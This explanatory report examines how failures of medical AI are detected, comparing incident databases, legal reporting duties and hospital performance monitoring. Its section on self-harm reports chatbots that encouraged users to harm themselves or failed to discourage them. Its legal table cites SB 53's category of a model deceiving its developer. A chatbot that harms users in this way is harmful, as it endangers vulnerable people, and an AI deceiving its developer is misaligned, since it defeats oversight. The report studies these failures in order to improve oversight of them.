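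The AIID and AIM figures come from Mengesha and colleagues, and the AIAAIC figure from *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). AIID had 657 incidents in May 2024 and has more than doubled since then. The growth could reflect more AI use, more news coverage or busier contributors. 123 named people sent in 84% of AIID's submissions. Most of them told AIID that they come across cases passively, while reading articles, and then submit them.

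The OECD calls AIM an "automated media discourse monitor". AIM processes news in four-day windows, so it may list one event twice if a second article appears a week later. AIAAIC's definition covers only an event "that becomes public", as *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes, so an error that stays inside a hospital can't qualify.

It is unclear what share of the entries concern health. AIM has a filter for healthcare, drugs and biotechnology, but none of the three databases appears to publish a health total. AIID and AIAAIC are not tailored to healthcare, according to *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*. The closest to a health-specific tracker is ECRI's reporting network, which was accepting reports of AI errors by August (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*).

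A researcher's choice of database can greatly affect the results. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyses 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from AIID. AIM uses software to pick incidents out of the news, so any conclusion about the whole set mostly reflects what that software picks.

The databases also sort their entries differently. AIID hosts several classification schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to the full database, according to Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* partly fills this gap by using a language model to rate the severity of AIID incidents across 13 types of harm. MIT's team says the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. But the model rates incidents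 one at a time, so it can't capture harm that builds up across many events.

### What the counts reveal about one harm

Mengesha and colleagues tested how much the databases reveal about a harm that probably occurs very often. They looked for conversations in which chatbots encouraged US users to harm themselves, or failed to discourage them. They searched AIID with a language model and found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Six of the 12 were about individual people, three described safety tests, and three were stories about many users.

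AIM had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the team removed duplicates and broader stories, one person's case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The team then estimated the size of the problem without incident reports, by combining figures published by OpenAI with estimates of how many people in the United States use chatbots. OpenAI had published the share of its weekly users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent (about 0.15%) and figures on how well its models respond to them.

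| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Estimated conversations with a poor response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share of conversations with a poor response | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

By these estimates, each chatbot conversation had become safer, but the total number of poor responses had grown because many more people were using chatbots. Someone who looked only at AIID might instead conclude that chatbots had become six times as dangerous.

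The estimates are rough. The team assumed that OpenAI's figures apply to other companies' chatbots, and its model gave only a 59% probability to the finding that use was growing while harm per conversation fell. A poor response does not necessarily injure anyone, so most of the four million conversations would not have made the news even if journalists had known about them.

Two of the broader stories account for nearly all the harm that the language model counted in AIID for 2025. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, so AIID contained some indication of the scale of the problem only because the company had measured it.

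### How one false record reached a database

Rebecca Green, an Australian patient, agreed to let an AI scribe record her first appointment with a urologist. After surgery for kidney stones in March, she read a letter from the urologist to her family doctor. It described her as taking small doses of psychedelic mushrooms and suggested that this might explain earlier bleeding around her kidney. Gefen (2026) reports in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* that Green had never taken them.

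Green was receiving compensation for a workplace injury and feared that a record of illegal drug use could affect her case. She complained, and the urologist apologised and corrected the letter. The urologist couldn't determine exactly how the claim got into it but thought it came from dictation or transcription. Australia's ABC published the story on 14 August 2026. The AI Incident Database lists the case as incident 1695, with the ABC article as its source and a date of 18 September.

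Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass to enter a database like this. The table compares Green's case with the hypothetical missed lung nodule described earlier.

| Filter | False drug use in Green's letter | Missed lung nodule |
|---|---|---|
| Someone detects the harm | Green read the letter and knew the claim was false | Nobody knew there was a nodule |
| Someone blames the AI | Green knew that a scribe had recorded the appointment | A later reviewer blames the radiologist |
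| A record survives | The letter and the correction | The radiologist's note, which doesn't mention the software |
| Someone discloses it | Green spoke to the ABC | Nobody has a story to tell |
| The database picks it up | The ABC article became an entry | There is no article to find |
| It fits the definition | Yes | Yes |

AIID's definition would already cover the nodule, so broadening it would not help. The case drops out at the first filter, for the same reason it never reaches the FDA. The databases do have an advantage, since Green's case got through to them and a device regulator might never have received it.

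Green needed no medical knowledge to spot the error because it was about her own life. The same was true of a healthy London man in his twenties who was invited to an eye screening for people with diabetes. He and a nurse checked his records and found AI-generated summaries, according to Fortune (2025).

Patients, like clinicians, are less likely to notice something missing. If the scribe had left out a symptom that Green mentioned, the letter might have looked complete to her. Dull errors are also less likely to become news. In 2026, Sebastian Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, according to SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026). In one test consultation, the clinician suggested a thumb splint but then chose a wrist brace, and a scribe recorded that the splint had been put on. The researchers found the error because they were checking the notes,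 but a real patient might never have read that note, and a newspaper probably would not have reported it.

Lawsuits add a different set of failures to incident databases. AIAAIC has entries on nH Predict, a program that US insurers have used to estimate how long patients need care after leaving hospital. *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools* (2025) draws on AIAAIC and two lawsuit trackers to study cases of this kind. Lawyers can combine the experiences of many patients, so a lawsuit may expose a pattern that no single patient could see. But a lawsuit depends on people knowing they have lost something, such as payment for their care.

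Failures without visible harm can still enter the databases through researchers, as happened with the three safety tests in AIID. In those cases, the researchers had already looked for the failure, and the database recorded what they found.

### What the law makes AI companies report

A legal duty to report could reveal failures that journalists never hear about. AI laws in the European Union and California both impose such a duty, but with very different thresholds.

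| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days in most cases, 10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure |
| Article 73, for medical devices | The same providers | Breaches of fundamental rights law only | 15 days in most cases |
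| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI | Death or injury from loss of control or from theft of or tampering with a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act has a narrower duty for medical devices because device law already requires companies to report injuries. Hospitals and other users must tell the provider about a serious incident immediately, which the European Commission's draft guidance interprets as within 24 hours, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). The draft also treats misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as possible malfunctions, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. A drop in the lung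 software's accuracy would still fall under device law, although the draft's approach could help catch failures that are visible only in an error rate.

The remaining duty for devices might cover unequal errors. If the software missed far more cancers in one racial group than in others, that could be unlawful discrimination. But someone would first have to compare the groups, and Article 73 alone doesn't produce that comparison.

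The start date has also moved from 2 August 2026, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. An amendment that took effect in July postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice reporting will presumably wait until then.

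Chatbots may come under a separate part of the Act, which requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has a mandate to combine these reports with the ones on high-risk systems or to publish them.

California's SB 53 targets catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. If a chatbot's bad advice on drug doses injured 200 people in separate conversations, the developer would probably not have to report it under the law. SB 53 also exempts incident reports from public records requests, according to Sidley, and the state will publish only an annual summary with identifying details removed. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, adopts California's definition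 of catastrophic risk.

As under the device rules, the deadlines in both laws start only once a company learns of an incident.

### The case for keeping the databases

Defenders of the databases can argue that they are useful even without producing rates. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes AIID as inspired by aviation's incident reporting and intended for product managers, risk officers and engineers. A single well-described failure can change what these people do. A clinic that read about Green's case, for instance, might require a doctor to check each letter against the appointment before sending it.

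*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) reports that teachers have used AIID in classrooms to explain how AI causes harm, and that researchers have used it to inform ethical risk assessments in healthcare. The classification schemes are useful even when the counts are not. One separates harms that have happened from harms that might, and another sorts failures by technical cause. A hospital could use both as a checklist when deciding what to monitor.

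People notice things that automated monitoring misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services built on generative AI, in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors detected the rest. Some harms are apparent only to the person affected, and a public database gives that person a way to report them when no regulator covers the product.

These are good reasons to keep the databases, but the comparison with aviation is weak in one respect. AIID mostly collects incidents already reported in the press rather than confidential accounts from the people involved, so it includes few of the small, embarrassing errors that make aviation's reports useful.

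### A study that would measure their value

No published study appears to have measured how many of the same health incidents are in the trackers, regulators' files and hospital records. Researchers could begin with the first two, but the result would be misleading on its own. Suppose the trackers hold 60 health incidents from one year, regulators hold 100, and 20 are in both. Ecologists estimate animal populations from overlaps like this, using a method called capture-recapture:

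estimated total = 60 × 100 ÷ 20 = 300 incidents

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. But a news story can prompt a manufacturer to file a report, which would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. An error that nobody noticed can't be on either list, so the 300 would not include it.

Hospital records could supply those missing errors. Researchers could reuse the two samples proposed earlier for measuring underreporting, one of errors that users can see immediately and one of errors that only later diagnoses reveal. They could draw a third from software outside the device rules by comparing AI scribes' notes with recordings of the appointments. They would then search for each error in the trackers, MAUDE and the hospitals' own incident systems.

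Matching the records would require the software version and the other details suggested earlier for the FDA's forms. Sebin and Karaman Sebin want every AI incident report to include these details, but news stories often won't include them.

The researchers would probably find almost none of the same events in the trackers. If none of 300 errors turned up, they could be 95% confident that the trackers capture less than about 1% of such errors. That would be a harsh test of databases meant to warn people, since a single entry can be enough to warn them of a fault.

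A fairer test would group the 300 errors by cause and search the trackers for each fault. Suppose the errors came from 40 faults, and the trackers had entries on 12. If five of those 12 were missing from regulators' files, or reached regulators months later, hospitals and regulators would have good reason to read the trackers regularly. The researchers should also check which sample the 12 came from. If all 12 were faults that a user could notice immediately, the trackers would be useful for chatbots and scribes but add almost nothing on missed cancers.

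## Whether measuring performance finds the missing failures

Active surveillance starts with a list of patients instead of a complaint, so it can find errors that nobody noticed at the time. Researchers called for more of it in an editorial published with *The BMJ*'s study of late device reports in March 2025. According to BMJ Group, they accepted that MAUDE could be a "useful adjunct" but described support for active surveillance, using data from routine care, as essential to making devices safer.

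Research on hip implants is an encouraging precedent. Callahan, Fries and colleagues (2019), in *Medical device surveillance with electronic health records*, trained software to find complications in the clinical notes of Stanford patients who had had hip replacements. It found more than six times as many as the coded entries in the records. The extra cases revealed differences between implants that the codes alone had not. But this worked because a doctor had already written down that an implant was loose or infected. A radiologist who misses a nodule writes that the scan is clear, so finding the error also requires comparing the note with what happened to the patient later.

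The FDA can use a system called Sentinel to search insurance claims for problems with drugs. The Incidental Economist's *For safety, we should track medical devices* explains that the United States had no equivalent for devices because claims list the procedure but not the make and model of the implant. Software would be even harder to trace, because the bill for a chest scan wouldn't normally show that an algorithm had read it, let alone which version.

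Great Britain has required manufacturers to actively track the safety and performance of their devices since 16 June 2025, according to *First major overhaul of medical device regulation comes into force* (2025), an announcement from the MHRA, the British regulator.

Testing before sale leaves much unknown about AI devices. Lunde (2026) looked at 1,357 that the FDA had authorised by December 2025 and could link only 34 to a registered prospective trial. Researchers had evaluated three for their effect on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

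### How a hospital monitors a model

To measure the lung software's performance, a hospital first has to keep a record each time the software reads a scan. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) propose a standard format for these records, called MedLog, in *A global log for medical AI*. Each record includes a time and an identifier, the model and its version, the user, the patient, the input, the model's internal workings, the output, the outcome and any feedback. The hospital can add the outcome months later, using the identifier to find the record.

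The next step is to link each output to ground truth. For the lung software, that means matching patients to biopsy results and to a cancer registry, which includes patients diagnosed at other hospitals in the region. The hospital can then count the cancers the software found and missed, and break them down by software version, scanner, age, sex and race.

Finally, the hospital needs to decide in advance what result will trigger an investigation. It could run a new statistical test each month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, but then it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A common alternative is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which carries evidence over from one patient to the next. To watch for a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85%, the hospital would update a running total after every confirmed cancer:

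- if the software missed the cancer, add 0.405
- if the software found the cancer, subtract 0.057, but never go below zero

These numbers reflect how strongly each result points to a fall in sensitivity. A miss is 1.5 times as likely at 85% sensitivity as at 90%, and 0.405 is the natural logarithm of 1.5. If the hospital investigated whenever the total reached 3, it would detect the fall after about 180 cancers on average and have a false alarm roughly once every 1,800 cancers. A lower threshold would detect the fall sooner but cause more false alarms.

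### The sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model in 2018 to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on records from 38,455 stays at their own hospital.

Researchers measured the Epic Sepsis Model's AUROC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. A coin toss would score 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the researchers found 63%, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model sent alerts for 18% of the hospitalised patients, and an alert was right 12% of the time. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%, according to NHLBI's *Widely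 used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. In 7% of all sepsis cases, the model caught sepsis that clinicians had missed, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

No published account seems to mention an adverse event report about the model from before the test, though some may exist. It's unclear whether Epic had to file any, because the law exempts some decision-support software. Nurses and doctors must have noticed that most alerts were wrong, but they would have needed a count of every sepsis case, including those with no alert, to know that the model missed two-thirds of them.

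Part of the gap between 63% and Epic's figures exists because Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis and its onset differently. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and ignored any score produced after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used an imprecise definition. Michigan's test is closer to what a hospital wants to know, because a warning is of little use once the doctor has ordered antibiotics.

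Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, while the old version ran silently on the same patients.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
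| AUROC across the four systems | 65% to 84% | 82% to 92% |
| Share of alerts that were right, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version did better at every site, but the sites differed greatly. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one hospital had to send an alert at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that earlier research also found the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. A hospital therefore can't judge how well the model works there from a good national average.

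The Michigan study found the problem by measuring performance, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first version four years later, in August 2025.

### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter depends on an algorithm, though it isn't AI. It shines red and infrared light through a fingertip, and its software uses a table built from earlier measurements to convert the result into an estimate of blood oxygen (Lee and Patel, *Pulse Oximeters*). Doctors can check the estimate with a blood sample from an artery.

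A study published in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in December 2020 compared the two measurements. It looked for patients with a reassuring oximeter reading of 92% to 96% whose true oxygen level was below 88%, and found this in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients, according to *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors. Later estimates of the difference are smaller. *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* estimates that hidden low oxygen is about twice as likely in Black patients as in white patients.

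In 2022, the FDA searched its reports and found 11,713 on prescription oximeters since 2000. Staff first read the 635 that mentioned skin or described a death. Of these, 99 might have involved an inaccurate reading, and three of those identified the patient as African American. Lee and Patel's team searched more widely and brought the number of reports about inaccurate readings to 1,398. Five mentioned an African American patient and seven a white patient, and 1,198 had too little information to explain the error. The search ran until August 2022, so some of these reports probably came after the study had drawn attention to the problem.

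People had evidently reported inaccurate oximeters many times, but almost none of the reports gave the patient's race. Even if they all had, they would have covered only the errors that somebody noticed. A nurse who sees a reading of 94% has no reason to suspect it unless someone also takes a blood sample. The researchers could find the bias because hospitals had already taken thousands of these samples for other reasons, and the results showed what the oximeter readings should have been.

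Before 2020, laboratory researchers had found that some oximeters overestimated oxygen in people with darker skin when their oxygen was low, according to *Improving the Accuracy and Equity of Pulse Oximeters*. Some manufacturers warned about it on their labels. But the tests required for sale were too small to show how much the error mattered. In the FDA's sample of 44 applications, the median study had 12 healthy volunteers. The agency recommended that at least two participants, or 15% if that was more, have dark skin (*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*).

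Studies based on hospital records have weaknesses too. The FDA points out that the blood sample and the oximeter reading are usually taken at slightly different times, and that one group of patients may be sicker than another. Despite these problems, it concluded that there was mounting evidence that oximeter accuracy differs by race and skin colour.

### How many cancers it takes to detect a fall

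The sepsis model and the oximeters had large errors in common conditions. A modest fall in the sensitivity of cancer screening is much harder to measure. Suppose a hospital accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85%. The number of confirmed cancers it needs is:

[(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) ÷ 0.05]² ≈ 252

The 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate, the 0.842 comes from the 80% chance of detection, and the 0.05 is the fall in sensitivity. Among 250 cancers, the hospital would expect about 25 misses at the old sensitivity and 37 or 38 at the new one. It would investigate if it counted 33 or more. If 0.5% of the people screened have cancer, a sample of 250 cancers requires about 50,000 screens.

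| Change to detect | Confirmed cancers needed | People screened |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people recalled for more tests rises from 5% to 7% | None | About 800 |
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 70% | About 20 | About 4,000 |
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 85% | About 250 | About 50,000 |
| The same fall, in a group that makes up a fifth of the people screened | About 250 in that group | About 250,000 |

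These figures assume that the hospital knows the old sensitivity was exactly 90%. If it also has to estimate the old sensitivity from its own patients, it needs about 540 cancers from before the change and 540 from after.

A national screening programme can reach these numbers. In the German breast-screening study, radiologists used AI for about five times as many women as the 50,000 needed. A hospital that screens 5,000 people a year would need ten years, during which the manufacturer might replace the software several times.

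Measurement works much faster for unnecessary recalls, because most people screened are healthy and the hospital doesn't have to wait for a diagnosis. That helps explain how the London breast-screening team noticed its software's high recall rate within about two weeks. Measurement is also faster for more common conditions. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* found that the sensitivity of commercial software for brain bleeds fell by 7.7 percentage points between validation and clinical use, which implies a drop from about 95% to 87%. Detecting a fall of that size takes about 70 bleeds, or 700 scans if one in ten shows a bleed.

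### When ground truth is missing, late or altered

All these calculations assume that the hospital eventually learns about every cancer. In practice, patients whose scans the software flags have more tests, while the others go home. Suppose the software finds 45 of 50 cancers, a sensitivity of 90%, and the hospital learns about two of the five it missed. The hospital would calculate a sensitivity of 45 out of 47, or 96%. If the true sensitivity then fell to 85% and the hospital again learned about 40% of the misses, it would calculate 93%, and the software would still appear to be doing better than promised.

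*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes that radiologists check a random sample of the X-rays that software reports as normal with no radiologist involved. Hospitals normally check quality by looking for disagreements between readers, but they can't do that when no person reads the X-ray. According to the paper, adverse event reports are unlikely to be enough, since people report so few device problems.

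Random audits are inefficient for rare diseases. If the software marks 9,000 scans as clear and five of them contain a cancer, radiologists would have to reread 1,800 on average to include one. They could concentrate on scans that scored just below the alert level, where misses are probably more common, and reread a smaller random sample of the rest in case the software gave some cancers very low scores.

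Linking to a cancer registry is cheaper than rereading scans and can find cancers diagnosed elsewhere, but the hospital has to wait for cancers to appear between screens or at the next one. The UK test of Google's software used 39 months of follow-up. If a hospital waited that long, a faulty version could read scans for more than three years before anyone knew.

Treatment can also change the outcome the model predicted. Suppose 100 patients would develop sepsis without early treatment, and the model correctly flags 60. If doctors treat those 60 early and prevent 20 cases, 80 patients still develop sepsis, of whom the model flagged 40. Its measured sensitivity is then 50% instead of 60%, and the 20 patients whose sepsis was prevented count as false alarms.

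Alerts can also cause false alarms to be counted as correct. In Wong's study, a patient counted as having a suspected infection if doctors ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and gave at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to do both. If the patient's organs were also failing for an unrelated reason, the patient would meet the definition of sepsis and the alert would count as correct. Epic trained the second version on this definition, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so a test using another definition might give a less favourable result.

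Measured performance also depends on the unit counted. At Michigan, the second version's AUROC was 82% when Wong's team counted each hospital visit once, but 72% when they counted every prediction, which the model made every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that earlier tests of the first version produced figures from 47% to 83%. Two hospitals can't compare their results unless they use the same definition, timing and unit.

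Running a model silently avoids the problem of treatment, because clinicians never see its output. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, an NHS trust tested chest X-ray software this way and used the results to choose the software's settings before clinical use. But a silent test can't show whether radiologists would have trusted a wrong output, so the hospital has to keep measuring once they can see the output.

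### What monitoring has found in hospitals

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026), one of the more detailed published accounts of routine monitoring, describes how the Mayo Clinic's radiology department monitors 17 algorithms it built itself. Together they run more than 10,000 times a week. Staff get automatic alerts about crashes, check weekly charts for unusual counts, and review each algorithm once a year.

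The weekly charts showed that two of the algorithms had stopped running. In one case, someone had changed the description that scanners attached to a type of image, so the system no longer sent those images to the algorithm. Before the department expanded its monitoring in 2024, it often learned of missing results from radiologists' complaints.

Another algorithm, which outlines arteries in the neck and brain, kept crashing. Staff reported many of the crashes, but each one looked different. The team found the cause only when it compared the crashes at the annual review. Most involved images from a new type of CT scanner, which were sometimes too large or too finely sliced for the software.

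Mayo's automatic alerts can detect a crash, but not a wrong result that looks complete, such as an outline around the wrong part of the body. The department still relies mainly on staff to report or correct these errors.

Noori and colleagues used MedLog at four sites. At one of them, an intensive care unit in Bern, staff had complained about frequent alarms from a model that predicts organ failure. The logs showed that 16.5% of alarms came in the first hour after admission, when doctors were already at the bedside, so the hospital stopped sending alarms during that hour.

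The logs also revealed a fault that nobody at the bedside had noticed. Among patients who were about to deteriorate, the model's average risk score fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the time since their last blood test grew to more than 22 hours. The model had apparently learned that doctors test patients more often when they are worried, and so gave lower scores to patients without recent tests. Its developers had looked for this problem before launch and found only a small effect, but they had excluded cases with missing measurements, where the problem was worst. A doctor who saw the score fall could easily have been reassured.

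In New York, the team logged 2.9 million predictions of whether patients would miss their appointments. The model predicted that 32% of patients with evening appointments would miss them, but 59% did. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the total, so the error barely affected the overall figures.

Bern also had an alarm that was probably false. A CUSUM comparing the model's accuracy for men and women briefly crossed its warning level in early 2026, then fell back. The team thinks the cause was the small number of patients in each 18-day period. A hospital that monitors many models and patient groups will have to investigate a lot of alarms like this.

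Some methods try to avoid waiting for ground truth. A drift alarm compares current patients, scans or scores with earlier ones, but it can miss concept drift. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, run several other models on the same brain scan and use their agreement to judge how far to trust a commercial product's answer. They tested the method, which needs no access to the product's inner workings, on 2,919 scans. It would presumably fail on bleeds that all the models miss.

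### Who can afford to do this

Few hospitals have a team like Mayo's, and even Mayo began monitoring in earnest about five years after it launched its first algorithm. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes the usual practice as occasional manual checks of average performance. A small hospital would have to pay for logging, data links and a statistician, and might still have too few patients to detect a fall in sensitivity.

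Hospitals could solve the numbers problem by pooling results. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* has so far tested only in simulation a federated design in which each hospital analyses its own data and shares just the results. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) warns that data kept in separate systems may limit monitoring across organisations. Pooling can also hide a local fault. If the software fails on one hospital's scanner, the average for 50 hospitals will hardly change, so the group would also need to check results by site and type of equipment.

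The FDA hasn't settled on a way to measure how AI devices perform in real use, though it asked for public comment on the question in 2025. When Marcus Schabacker announced ECRI's FDA contract on 18 November 2026, he said ECRI was looking for hospitals to take part but gave no timetable, contract value or names, according to Health Data Management. He also urged hospitals to decide who has the authority to take a device offline. Without that decision, a hospital could detect a fault and keep using the software.

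### Where reports still do better

Monitoring covers only what someone has chosen to measure. A hospital that tracks sensitivity won't discover that a program sometimes opens the wrong patient's scans, and a rare but dangerous drug dose may never noticeably change a monthly error rate. A single user could recognise either fault and report it the same day.

A person can also explain how an error happened, which is why Mui and colleagues want case reviews as well as monitoring. At Mayo, one chart showed a jump in how often radiologists accepted or rejected an algorithm's results. The team found that a new user had been clicking on the wrong algorithm's results, and improved the training materials.

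Clinicians' reactions to alerts also need checking. Noori's team kept logs on a model in Vietnam that warns of worsening tetanus. For one patient, clinicians dismissed or doubted five alerts that came within six hours of the patient's progression to the most severe stage of the disease. If they had reported those alerts as false alarms, the reports would probably have been wrong.

*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a hospital that uses both live feedback from clinicians and technical monitoring to check an AI agent built into its patient records. The paper argues that hospitals can't rely only on later audits or user complaints to check quality.

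### A head-to-head comparison

No published study seems to have compared reporting and measurement on the same products at the same time. To make this comparison, researchers could follow 40 hospitals, some of them small, that use the same AI devices for three years. Staff would be trained in reporting and given a good form. One team would see only the staff's reports, while a second would see only the logs and the patients' outcomes. Neither team would know the other's findings, but both would tell the hospital immediately about anything dangerous.

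An independent panel would decide which suspected faults were real, when each began and how many patients it affected. Specialists would also reread a sample of outputs to look for faults both teams had missed. The researchers could then compare how many faults each team found, how long it took, how many false alarms it raised and what it cost.

Suppose the panel confirmed 60 faults, of which both teams found 20, the reporting team alone found 10 and the measurement team alone found 30. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But the counts could mislead if the 10 were deadly and the 30 trivial, so the researchers should also compare the harm that each fault caused or could have caused. They should report results for small hospitals separately, because if measurement found little there, those hospitals might do better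 to spend the money on reporting and leave measurement to a national programme.
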